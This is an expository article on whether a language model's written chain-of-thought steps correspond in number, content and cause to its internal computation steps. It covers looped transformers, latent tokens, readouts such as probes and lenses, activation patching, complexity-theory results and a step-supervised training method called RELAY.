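# Matching chain-of-thought steps to internal computation steps, and what the match offers for interpretability

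## Written steps, internal steps and what a one-to-one match would mean

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives its answer. The model also computes internally, on lists of numbers that readers don't see. Some recent designs move part of the reasoning into this internal computation by running the same layers several times, or by adding positions that hold a list of numbers instead of a word. Researchers have trained some of these models so that each internal repetition corresponds to one written step. If the correspondence held, a person could follow the hidden computation by reading the matching text.

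Whether written steps correspond one-to-one to internal steps depends on what "correspond" means. A model may take the same number of internal steps as written steps but compute something different in them. A written step may also be recoverable from an internal state that has no effect on the model's later computation. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary and a few experimental tools.

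### From a prompt to a written chain

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the vector already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks:

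h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state h_ℓ is the model's vector at one token position after layer ℓ. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one complete computation from input to scores.

Each forward pass yields one new token, which the model appends to the input before running again. If x is the problem and z_1, z_2 and so on are the reasoning tokens, the model draws each z_i from a distribution P(z_i | z_1 … z_{i−1}, x), and then draws the answer y from P(y | z, x). A number the model has written is therefore an input to every later pass. Attention at later positions also uses the hidden states at earlier positions, which can hold information that is not in the text.

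A small arithmetic problem from Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, will serve as the example throughout:

3×2+6÷3 = 6+6÷3 = 6+2 = 8

Yu and colleagues split this chain at the equals signs. The solution to "3×2+6÷3" has three rounds, each counted as one reasoning step: "6+6÷3", then "6+2", then "8".

### Loops and latent tokens

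An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer has a short block of layers and applies it repeatedly:

e_0 = embed(x), and e_t = f(e_{t−1}) for t = 1, …, T

The embedding function turns the problem into vectors, f is the block, and e_t is the set of hidden states, one per token position, after iteration t. The model reads its answer from e_T. A block of k layers that runs L times has an effective depth of kL layers but the weights of only k. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) tested how well looping can substitute for separate layers. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer scored 0.0%, one layer looped twelve times scored 99.6%, and twelve separate layers scored 100%. Saunshi and colleagues also observe that writing a chain of thought is a kind of loop that produces one token per iteration.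 This resemblance raises the question of whether the iterations of one loop could be paired with those of the other.

In the equation above, the model receives the problem only once, at e_0, and after that only the state carries information about it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues call this a carry loop in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). Other models have a re-read loop, which receives the prompt x again at every iteration, so that e_t = f(e_{t−1}, x). What some experiments can show depends on which kind of loop the model has.

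Models can also reason without words by using latent tokens. The model reserves a run of positions before the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes how, at each position, the model uses the last-layer hidden state from the previous position directly as the next input. The model doesn't output a word, and the vector doesn't have to resemble any word's vector. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes Coconut, an early method of this type, in the same way.

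### Three counts of steps

"Step" can now mean a layer or iteration, a token position, or a reasoning step, and the counts of each are rarely equal. If every symbol in the example is one token and the first two rounds each end with their equals sign, the written solution takes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 tokens.

| A way to solve 3×2+6÷3 | Passes or iterations | Positions filled after the problem | Reasoning steps in the chain |
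|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 12-layer transformer that writes the chain | 11 passes of 12 layers each | 11 | 3 |
| Looped transformer with one iteration per round | 3 iterations | 1 (the answer) | 3 |
| Looped language model that writes the chain, with 4 iterations per token | 44 iterations | 11 | 3 |

The last row uses the training depth of Ouro, one of the model families that Olszowiec and colleagues examined. A looped language model like Ouro runs its loop for every token it writes, including the plus signs, so its iterations do not line up with reasoning steps unless someone designs them to.

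Designs with latent tokens add further ratios. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses K blocks of c latent tokens, with each block intended for one written step, so K steps correspond to Kc positions. The ratio can also go the other way. In a theoretical construction from *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), one generated token stands for L consecutive computation steps, and the intermediate steps never appear as text. A claim of a one-to-one match is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which internal unit pairs with which written unit.

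### Match in number, in content and in cause

Take the looped transformer in the second row of the table, which runs three iterations on a problem with three written rounds.

It has a *match in number*, meaning there are as many internal steps as written steps. This is easy to achieve because whoever runs the model chooses T, and Yu and colleagues set it to the number of operators in the problem, here three. A network with random weights would also have a match in number after three iterations.

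A *match in content* requires that written step t can be decoded from internal step t. In the example, e_1 should yield "6+6÷3", e_2 should yield "6+2", and e_3 should yield "8". A looped model could solve the problem correctly without meeting this requirement. It might leave the problem almost unchanged for two iterations and do the arithmetic in the third. It might also compute 3×2 and 6÷3 together in iteration 1, since neither result depends on the other, and then e_1 would already hold "6+2". The written chain does the multiplication first only because text has to put one operation before the other.

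A *match in cause* requires that changing the decoded content of internal step t changes the later steps and the answer in the way the written reasoning implies. For example, if the first 6 in "6+6÷3" became an 8, the next round should contain "8+2" and the answer should be 10. A model with a match in content may not behave this way. Its state after iteration 1 might contain a legible "6+6÷3" in a part that later iterations never use, because they compute the answer from a second copy of the original problem elsewhere in the same state. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the general point with a small network built so that one piece of information can be decoded from it but has no effect on its output.

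### Reading a hidden state

A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into words or numbers a person can read. Three readouts are common in this literature.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. To find the first product in the example, they would collect e_1 from thousands of problems, label each with the correct product, and test the probe on new problems. High accuracy shows that the product can be recovered from the state, but Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe may be computing the product itself. Given a state that contains only a 3 and a 2, it could learn to multiply them and report a 6 that the model never computed. They therefore prefer the simplest probe that works, and a comparison with a probe trained on random labels.

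The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate hidden state, giving scores W_U h_ℓ that show which tokens the model would rank highest if computation stopped there. This assumes that intermediate layers use the same format as the last one, which is often false early in an ordinary transformer. Looped models largely avoid this problem because, as Olszowiec and colleagues point out, every iteration ends at the same place in the network as the final one.

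The *Jacobian lens* corrects for the change of format. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. They measure how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final-layer state at the same or a later position t′, and they average that derivative over positions and over a thousand prompts:

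J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final, t′} / ∂h_{ℓ, t}, for t′ ≥ t

The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and applied the lens at the last token. The values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers, following the order of the calculation. They do not present Opus 4.5 as a looped model, and it had not yet written anything, so three reasoning steps happened in a single forward pass at one token position.

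Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the averaging favours directions in the hidden state whose effects stay similar across token positions and contexts. A quantity that the model uses differently in different places can be missing from the readout, so its absence is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

None of these readouts shows that the model uses the decoded content in the run being studied. The Jacobian lens comes closest because it is based on effects on later states, but those effects are averages over other prompts. Barez and colleagues advise treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention, and the same advice applies to the lenses.

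### Changing a hidden state

*Activation patching* is the standard intervention. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy all or part of a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and see how the output changes.

Geiger and colleagues turned this into a test of a specific hypothesis. For example, someone might believe that a network that adds three numbers first stores the sum of the first two at some location. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copy only the values at that location from the second run into the first. The original runs output 6 and 15. If the belief is right, the patched run should output 4+5+3 = 12. The hypothesis passes in full only if the patched network's output matches the arithmetic for every pair of inputs.

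The same test works on the running example with a second problem of the same shape and length:

4×2+9÷3 = 8+9÷3 = 8+3 = 11

An experimenter can run the looped transformer on both problems and stop after iteration 1. The first problem's state should decode as "6+6÷3" and the second's as "8+9÷3". The experimenter then copies only the part of the second state that decodes as its first number, 8, over the corresponding part of the first state. The altered state should represent "8+6÷3". If the remaining iterations do what the written rounds describe, e_2 will decode as "8+2" and the answer will be 10.

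The prediction of 10 is useful because neither problem has that answer. An answer of 11 would mean that the transplanted part held more than the first number, perhaps the second problem's finished result. An answer of 8 would suggest that later iterations did not use the transplanted part and used something else, such as a surviving copy of "3×2". But the transplanted number is also 8, so a model that merely printed it would give the same answer. An experiment needs many pairs of problems to rule out such coincidences. The three-number sums that Geiger and colleagues use do not have this problem. The transplanted number there is 4+5 = 9, and the predicted output of 12 differs both from it and from the original answers, 6 and 15.

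Even an answer of 10 supports only the claim about the number that was moved. The model that computes both 3×2 and 6÷3 in iteration 1 would also answer 10, because its state holds a 6 and a 2, and the swap turns them into an 8 and a 2. Moving the 9 from "8+9÷3" instead would separate this model from one that follows the written order. The altered state should then read "6+9÷3", and the written rounds lead to 6+3 = 9. A model that had already done its division would not use the new dividend and would answer 8. Showing a match in cause for the whole round therefore requires testing each quantity in it.

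In a carry loop, copying the entire state proves nothing about what the state contains, although it avoids the need to find the part that holds the 8. Once the second problem's e_1 has replaced the first's, the model computes e_2 = f(e_1) and e_3 = f(e_2) with no other input, so every later number matches the second problem's own run, and the answer is 11 whatever e_1 contains. The same swap at e_0, before any arithmetic, also gives 11. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a place a complete cut and prove that patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input.

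In a re-read loop, iterations 2 and 3 still receive "3×2+6÷3" from the prompt, so the outcome of swapping the whole state is not fixed in advance. The swap can show whether the model relies more on the carried state or on the prompt, but it still cannot show which content in the state affected the result.

The partial swap's own weak point is finding the right part to swap. In one approach, Gurnee and colleagues use a readout, the Jacobian lens, to choose the part. They exchange two of the lens's token directions and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they swap its internal "spider" for "ant", its top answer becomes 6.

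Another approach trains a search to find a part whose transplant produces the predicted output, but its results call for more caution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally, though Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute this reading of one case. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that a learned direction can move the output further than the whole state that contains it, three times as far in one small model judging film reviews. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the network's own effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. In the arithmetic test, a search rewarded for producing 10 could find some way of producing 10, whether or not the model normally uses it. The result is stronger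 evidence if the same part also works on problems not used in the search, and if it moves the output no further than the hypothesis predicts.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues contrast a faithful explanation with a merely plausible one, which seems reasonable to people whether or not it describes the model. The chain "6+6÷3, 6+2, 8" is plausible to anyone who knows arithmetic, but its plausibility is not evidence about how the model computed the answer.

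Match in cause is stricter than faithfulness in the usual sense, because it also specifies where in the model each written step takes place. For example, a model might compute 6 and 2 in parallel in its middle layers and add them later. Its chain would then name the quantities that led to the answer, but no internal step would match "6+6÷3". A model can also match its chain in number and in content and still be unfaithful, if it stores the steps in one part of its state and gets the answer from another.

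The same mismatch can occur in an ordinary model without loops or latent tokens. If its hidden states already determine the answer 8 before it writes "6+6÷3", its text may still be identical to that of a model that needs every round to reach that answer.

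## What the theorems say about iterations replacing written steps

A looped transformer can reproduce a written chain of thought internally, using one iteration for each token of text. Saunshi and colleagues proved this by constructing weights that do it. Other theorems show that a looped transformer can often reach the same answer in far fewer iterations than the chain has steps, using intermediate results that don't appear in the chain. Its iterations therefore don't have to match the written steps one-to-one.

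### One iteration for each written token

Saunshi and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that, for any ordinary transformer that writes out a chain of thought, some looped transformer ends with the same final token. The ordinary transformer has k layers, reads a problem of n tokens and then writes m tokens, always choosing the token with the highest score. The looped transformer receives the problem followed by m dummy tokens and runs for m iterations. Its block has k layers plus a constant number of extra layers and attention heads, and its hidden states are longer by an amount proportional to log(n + m).

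In the running example, the ordinary transformer reads "3×2+6÷3=" and writes "6+6÷3=6+2=8", so n is 8 and m is 11. The dummy tokens reserve eleven blank positions, which the looped transformer fills from left to right. Every hidden state carries three extra numbers in binary: its own position, the position before it, and a counter for the current iteration. With 19 positions in total, each of these numbers takes five bits. Iteration t then works as follows:

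1. The k original layers run at every position. At the last filled position, n + t − 1, they produce the vector from which the ordinary transformer would choose its next token.
2. A small feed-forward network finds the highest-scoring token and replaces the vector with that token's embedding. This stands in for writing a token and reading it back in.
3. An attention layer shifts every result one position to the right, so the new token arrives at position n + t.
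4. A mask compares each position with the counter and restores everything before position n + t to what it held when the iteration began.
5. The counter goes up by one.

Positions after n + t also change, but later iterations overwrite them with values that do not depend on their earlier contents, so each iteration in effect adds one token and leaves the rest unchanged.

Each iteration here corresponds to one token, which is a smaller unit than a reasoning step. The first round, "6+6÷3=", therefore takes six iterations. To complete it in one, the block would have to fill six positions at once, but this construction has no way to do that.

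At the level of tokens, though, the match is about as strong as it could be. After iteration t, position n + t holds exactly the embedding of written token t. Apart from the position numbers and the counter, the next iteration uses only token embeddings, so the state cannot hold a second copy of the computation elsewhere. Replacing the embedding of the first "6" with that of an "8" after iteration 1 would have the same effect as editing the written text at that point and letting the ordinary transformer continue.

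The construction therefore copies whatever role the written tokens had in the original model. If the ordinary transformer would continue from the edited "8" to "8+2" and "10", the looped one will too. If the ordinary transformer computes the answer directly from the problem without using its chain, the looped one won't use its internal chain either, so that chain will be just as unfaithful as the written one.

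The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist. The proof does not cover training, and a model trained to give correct answers could end up with quite different weights. The simulation also does not reduce the number of steps, since it replaces m tokens with m iterations.

### Seven products or three rounds

Saunshi and colleagues prove another theorem, about multiplying elements of a finite group, that is evidence against a one-to-one match. A group is a set with an operation that combines two elements into a third. For example, the rearrangements of five cards form a group, where the operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. The order of the elements may matter, but the placement of brackets does not, so (ab)c equals a(bc).

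Suppose the task is to multiply eight elements, a to h. A written chain would normally keep a running product, which takes seven multiplications in sequence:

ab → abc → abcd → abcde → abcdef → abcdefg → abcdefgh

Since brackets don't matter, the elements can also combine in pairs:

- Round 1: ab, cd, ef, gh
- Round 2: abcd, efgh
- Round 3: abcdefgh

This also takes seven multiplications, but the four in round 1 are independent, so they can happen at the same time, as can the two in round 2. For n elements, the running product needs n − 1 steps, while the pairwise method needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up. With 1,024 elements, that is 1,023 steps compared with 10 rounds.

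A single looped transformer layer can carry out the pairwise method. In each iteration, two attention heads at each position fetch the two elements to combine. The feed-forward network then works as a multiplication table, with one neuron for every possible pair of elements. It writes the product and erases the position's previous element.

The running product and the pairwise rounds share only three results: ab, abcd and abcdefgh. The looped model never computes abc, abcde, abcdef or abcdefg. After round 1, the state contains cd but not c, and many values of c are compatible with the same cd, so abc can't be recovered from it. The looped model therefore doesn't match the running product in content, and a better probe would not change that.

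The looped model is still interpretable, because every value in it has a plain meaning and swapping cd for another product would change the later results exactly as the pairwise method predicts. It would match a written chain that listed "ab, cd, ef, gh", then "abcd, efgh", then "abcdefgh", with one line per iteration. Whether a model matches the chain of thought therefore depends on which correct chain it is compared with.

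### The size and depth of a calculation

The eight-element example illustrates a more general difference. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a calculation as a graph in which each node is an input or an operation and each arrow shows that one result feeds into another. The graph's size is the number of nodes it contains. Its depth is the number of arrows along the longest route that starts at an input and ends at an output.

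For "3×2+6÷3", the graph has three operations but a depth of only two, because the multiplication and the division can happen together.

Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can evaluate any such graph in a number of steps proportional to its size. At each step, the model looks up the results it needs among the tokens already written, performs one operation and writes down the result. They also prove that a looped transformer can evaluate the graph in a number of iterations proportional to its depth, by computing all the nodes at each level at once. The same holds for Coconut-style latent tokens.

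The looped model needs greater width to achieve its speed. Its number of parameters has to grow with the size of the graph, whereas the chain-writing model only needs enough parameters for the individual operations. The proofs also allow a different model for each input length, which is a common assumption in circuit theory but an unusual way to build a language model.

Size and depth depend on the method of calculation, and the same problem can be solved by several methods. The running product of eight elements takes seven operations and has a depth of seven, so a looped model that followed it would gain nothing. The pairwise method also takes seven operations but has a depth of three.

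These results show how many steps are enough. To show that a chain sometimes needs more steps than a loop, Xu and Sato use classes of circuits. TCᵈ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n and a depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In their setting, looped transformers that run for (log n)ᵈ iterations solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, while chains of (log n)ᵈ tokens solve only problems in TCᵈ⁻¹. If TCᵈ is larger than TCᵈ⁻¹, as complexity theorists generally assume, the loop can solve some problems that the equally long chain cannot.

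*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025), an earlier version of the comparison, explains why short chains add so little. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many texts of about log n tokens. A shallow circuit can examine all of them in parallel, so writing one out gives the model hardly any new power. An iteration of a loop can change the hidden states at every position, which together hold far more information than one token.

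### Finding a path in a graph

Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. A person solving it in writing would probably follow the edges one by one. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) constructed a looped transformer that solves it for a graph of n vertices in only log₂ n iterations, rounded up.

The input is a table of which vertices have an edge between them, together with the start and end vertices and n³ padding tokens. Padding tokens are blanks that give the model extra positions to compute in. At the start, the model records B₀(i, j), which is true if i and j are the same vertex or an edge leads from i to j. Each iteration then applies a two-layer block:

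C(i, k, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if C(i, k, j) is true for at least one k

The padding position for (i, k, j) checks whether a path from i to j can go through k. The position for (i, j) then checks whether any k works. If the model starts with paths of at most one edge, it covers all paths of up to two edges after one iteration, four after two and eight after three. For 32 vertices it needs five iterations and 32,768 padding tokens, even if the only path has 31 edges.

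The hidden states record, for each pair of vertices, whether a path exists, and the last layer extracts the entry for the pair in question. The model never selects a route, so the order of its iterations doesn't match the steps of a written solution that goes from the start to a second vertex, then to a third.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to log n can solve only problems in TC⁰, which already contains every problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve without a chain. Reachability almost certainly lies outside TC⁰. So unless a standard conjecture is false, no chain with one token per iteration, or even a hundred, could solve reachability for graphs of all sizes.

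Written steps could still match the iterations if they were longer. If each step contained the whole table B_ℓ, a network of 32 vertices would take five steps of 1,024 entries each, or 5,120 entries in total. The text would follow the iterations exactly, but hardly anyone would write or read it instead of a path with at most 31 edges.

Logarithmically many iterations may also be close to the minimum. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a conjecture that networks of computers with limited memory need at least logarithmically many rounds to decide whether a sparse graph is connected.

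Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, extended the result from reachability to whole classes of problems. With polynomially many padding tokens and (log n)ᵈ iterations, looped transformers solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, using the same weights for every input length. The proof assumes an idealised attention mechanism and numbers whose precision grows slowly with input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that with constant precision the class shrinks to ACᵈ, whose circuits have the same depth but no majority gates.

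Some problems probably need more than a few iterations, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, because each gate may need the output of the one before it. Chains of polynomial length can solve such problems. By the simulation theorem, a looped transformer can also solve them if it runs for as many iterations as the chain has tokens, but then it loses its speed advantage.

### Chains that depend on chance

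The simulation theorem assumes that the model always writes its highest-scoring token. Language models often draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute, and Xu and Sato point out that the theorem does not directly apply to this case.

They show that the difference matters for approximate counting. One example is estimating how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a logical formula made of alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Checking every combination takes too long when there are many variables, but a randomised algorithm can draw samples and estimate the total to any desired accuracy with high probability. No known deterministic algorithm is as accurate and as fast.

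A model that samples its reasoning tokens can run a randomised algorithm, because each sampled token is a random choice that later tokens can use. In Xu and Sato's definition, a looped transformer samples only its output tokens and computes everything between them deterministically. They prove that a chain of thought of polynomial length can reliably estimate the answers to some counting problems for which a looped transformer can't do so in any polynomial number of iterations. The proof assumes that randomised approximation is strictly more powerful than deterministic approximation for these kinds of problems.

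In an experiment, both types of model were trained to produce random valid colourings of a graph, in which neighbouring vertices must have different colours. The chain-writing model came closer to choosing uniformly among all the valid colourings, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set.

One prompt can lead to many different written chains but only one sequence of deterministic internal states. Those states might match one of the chains, such as the one that takes the highest-scoring token at every point, but they cannot match all of them.

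### One token for several iterations

The looped models discussed so far run all their iterations before they answer, but language models such as Ouro run a new set of iterations for each token they write. Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* studies how much of a calculation such a model can leave out of its text.

Zhou and Lu start from a queue machine, a simple theoretical computer whose memory consists of lists. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of every list, adds a new one at the back, and may change its internal state. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can. In an earlier construction, a transformer wrote one token for each machine step. Zhou and Lu's looped transformer performs one machine step in each iteration and writes a token only after L iterations.

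The worked example uses one list of seven symbols and L = 3. Starting from machine state 6, the model moves through states 7 and 8 internally and then writes state 9. Its next token is state 12. At each step, the model needs the symbol that the machine added six steps earlier. Each token covers three steps, so that symbol is always two tokens back. The iteration that needs it can read it from the values that the same iteration stored at that earlier position.

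| Quantity | Effect of raising the number of iterations per token from 1 to L |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | Falls by a factor of L |
| Earlier positions that attention must reach | Falls by a factor of L |
| Times the block runs | No change |
| Total stored internal state | No change |

The construction works for any L up to a limit set by the machine's memory use. The total sequential work stays the same, so the length of the text doesn't indicate how much computation produced it. If the three rounds of the running example were machine steps, a model with L = 3 would perform all of them and write only "8".

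The steps missing from the text are still easy to read from the hidden states. After every iteration, the hidden state has the same format as the embedding of a written machine state, so the logit lens applied after the first iteration would give state 7. Each iteration also computes its result from the state left by the previous one. The iterations therefore match the full list of machine steps in number, content and causal structure, while the visible text contains only every Lth step.

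The tokens in Zhou and Lu's proof are symbols of a theoretical machine, not sentences. The proof assumes that the input is already in the model's stored state, correctly arranged, and they do not show that reading a prompt would put it there. They also do not claim that training would produce such a model.

### Why efficiency can pull a model away from the chain

The constructions permit a match of any strength between iterations and written steps. A looped model may reproduce a chain token by token, with each token playing the same causal role as in the text. It may perform every step but show only some of them, or it may answer every problem correctly while computing hardly any of the chain's intermediate results. All three models would score the same on an accuracy test.

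The number of iterations partly determines which of them training produces. If the model has fewer iterations than the chain has operations, it must do several operations at once to solve the problem. Saunshi and colleagues trained a looped one-layer model to add 32 numbers, using only sums and answers, with no written steps. A running total takes 31 additions, but the model solved nearly all the problems with twelve iterations.

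Xu and Sato found a sharper threshold when they trained looped transformers to multiply 64 group elements. Accuracy was 0.8% with four iterations and 100% with six, the number of rounds the pairwise method needs. Models that wrote a chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32.

Ordinary transformers show a similar pattern across their layers. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, which is again a running product in a group. For each depth, they found the longest sequence on which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The number of layers required grew with the logarithm of the length, by about 4.8 layers for each doubling. According to their fitted line, 24 layers are enough for roughly 300 rearrangements, so the models cannot have been doing one product per layer.

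None of these experiments examined the hidden states, so they do not establish that the models used pairwise products. But they rule out one operation per iteration or layer, and they show that models can learn such shortcuts through training, not just that the shortcuts exist in theory.

Other factors favor sequential computation. Parallel methods need space, and the reachability construction would use 262,144 padding tokens for a network of only 64 vertices. A narrow model may have to work more sequentially. Some problems have no known shortcut because each result depends on the one before. Training may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. The full title of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) adds "But Only with the Right Data", and the paper cites earlier work in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

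A model given as many iterations as the chain has steps doesn't need a shortcut, but it could still use one. With seven iterations for eight elements, it could compute the running product one element at a time, or it could multiply in pairwise rounds, finish in three iterations, and leave the result unchanged for the other four. Training that checks only the final answer rewards both methods equally. Zhou and Lu describe a related difficulty for models that write one token per L iterations. Next-token prediction checks only the states that appear as text, so nothing directly trains the steps in between, and they conjecture that models may struggle to learn those steps from pretraining alone.

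## Training a looped transformer to produce one written step per iteration

A looped model trained only on answers is free to skip written steps or combine several in one iteration. Yu and colleagues removed much of this freedom by also penalising the model after each iteration if its hidden states failed to predict the matching written step. They call the method RELAY ("REasoning through Loop Alignment iterativelY"). The preprint appeared in February 2025. The version published in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, has the same experiments and adds a section on limitations.

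An ordinary chain-of-thought model often makes mistakes on problems longer than those in its training data. A looped model handles longer problems better but doesn't show its steps. Yu and colleagues mainly wanted the looped model to write out its steps on long problems so that the ordinary model could learn from them.

### Fitting the rounds into a fixed number of positions

The three rounds of the running example contain six, four and one tokens, but the model has the same number of positions in every iteration, here one for each of the eight tokens in "3×2+6÷3=". Yu and colleagues therefore place each round at the right-hand end and fill the space before it with padding tokens:

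| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 3 | × | 2 | + | 6 | ÷ | 3 | = |
| Target for e_1 | – | pad | 6 | + | 6 | ÷ | 3 | = |
| Target for e_2 | – | – | – | pad | 6 | + | 2 | = |
| Target for e_3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | pad | 8 |

The dashes are padding tokens. The training loss excludes all of them except the last one before each round, which marks where the round begins. Anyone decoding a state can start at the right and stop at the first padding token.

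With this layout, the decoded text changes differently from one iteration to the next. In the first iteration, the product 6 replaces the 2 at position 3, and everything to its right stays in place. In the second, "6÷3" becomes "2", so the first 6 and the plus sign also have to move two positions to the right.

### The two losses

The looped model has two output layers with separate weights. One predicts the final answer y from the last state, e_T. The other, the reading head, is a linear layer that predicts the written round from each e_t. It predicts all the tokens of a round at once, and its training loss is

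L_iter = (1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} CrossEntropy(P(z̃_t | e_t), z̃_t) ⊙ M_t

Here z̃_t is the padded target for round t. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the head assigns to the correct token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The mask M_t is 1 at the positions that count and 0 at the others. For e_2 it is 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1, which covers one padding token and the four tokens of "6+2=".

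The full loss adds the usual penalty for a wrong answer:

L_ans = CrossEntropy(P(y | e_T), y)

L = L_ans + λ L_iter

Yu and colleagues set λ to 1, so the two parts have equal weight, and found no need to tune it. The plain looped model in their comparisons learns from L_ans alone.

L_iter rewards a state when the reading head can produce the right text from it. L_iter has no term for what else the state contains or which part of it the next iteration uses.

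### Three tasks with different kinds of steps

Yu and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic and on two problems that people usually solve by filling in a table.

The edit distance task is to calculate how much editing is needed to turn one string into another by inserting, deleting or replacing letters. For "otml" and "ottml", the written chain is a table with four rows of five numbers, and each row is one round.

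The third task asks for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest run of rising numbers that remains after deleting some of the numbers in a list. The chain gives, for each number in the list, the length of the longest such run that ends there. Yu and colleagues put ten of these lengths in each round and repeat the last one if there are too few:

- Round 1: for 103 110 145 217 233 18 30 82 141 150, write 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5
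- Round 2: for 159 161 167 239, write 6 7 8 9 9 9 9 9 9 9

The answer is 9, the largest number in the chain.

| Task | Iterations | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | One per operator | Up to 15 operators | 15 to 25 |
| Edit distance | One per letter of the shorter string | Up to 30 letters | 30 to 40 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | One per ten numbers, rounded up | Up to 100 numbers | 100 to 120 |

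All the models have three layers, hidden states of 256 numbers and four attention heads. Each model trains on all three tasks together, with a million problems per task, and a token at the start of the input identifies the task. Every position in the looped models can attend to every other, while the ordinary model can attend only to earlier tokens, as is usual for models that write text.

### Accuracy on longer problems

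All three kinds of model answered nearly every problem correctly at the lengths used in training. On longer problems, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, the plain looped model did much better, and the looped model with step supervision did best. Yu and colleagues report that more than 90% of the step-supervised model's reasoning tokens were correct even at the longest test lengths.

The gain over the plain looped model may not come from step supervision alone. The plain model was trained at twice the supervised model's learning rate. Its loss also gave edit distance ten times and the subsequence task five times the weight of arithmetic, while the supervised model's loss weighted all three equally. Both looped models have an advantage over the ordinary one because the experimenter sets the correct number of iterations for each problem. The subsequence test extends the loop only slightly,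 from 10 iterations for the longest training lists to 12 for a list of 120 numbers.

The strongest evidence for a match in content comes from the accuracy of individual tokens. For lists of 105 numbers, the chain has 11 rounds, each with ten lengths and a separator, for a total of 121 tokens. Yu and colleagues measured how often each token was correct, both in the looped model's chains and in chains that the ordinary model generated itself. The table gives the range of accuracy across the ten lengths in selected rounds.

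| Round | Looped model with step supervision | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.85–0.89 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.53–0.79 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| 11 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.09–0.45 |

The reading head was trained on at most ten rounds of this task, yet it decoded an eleventh almost perfectly. It has therefore not just memorised what to print at each iteration.

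The ordinary model kept formatting its output correctly long after the content had become wrong, and its separators were at least 98% accurate in every round. At length 101, by contrast, its first ten rounds were almost entirely correct, but nearly every token of the eleventh was wrong, including the separator.

### Why correct answers are a poor filter for chains

A simpler way to get longer solutions is to let the ordinary model write its own, keep those that end in the correct answer, and train on them. Yu and colleagues tried this with two answer checks, one against the true answers and one against the plain looped model's answers. Both improved the ordinary model only slightly.

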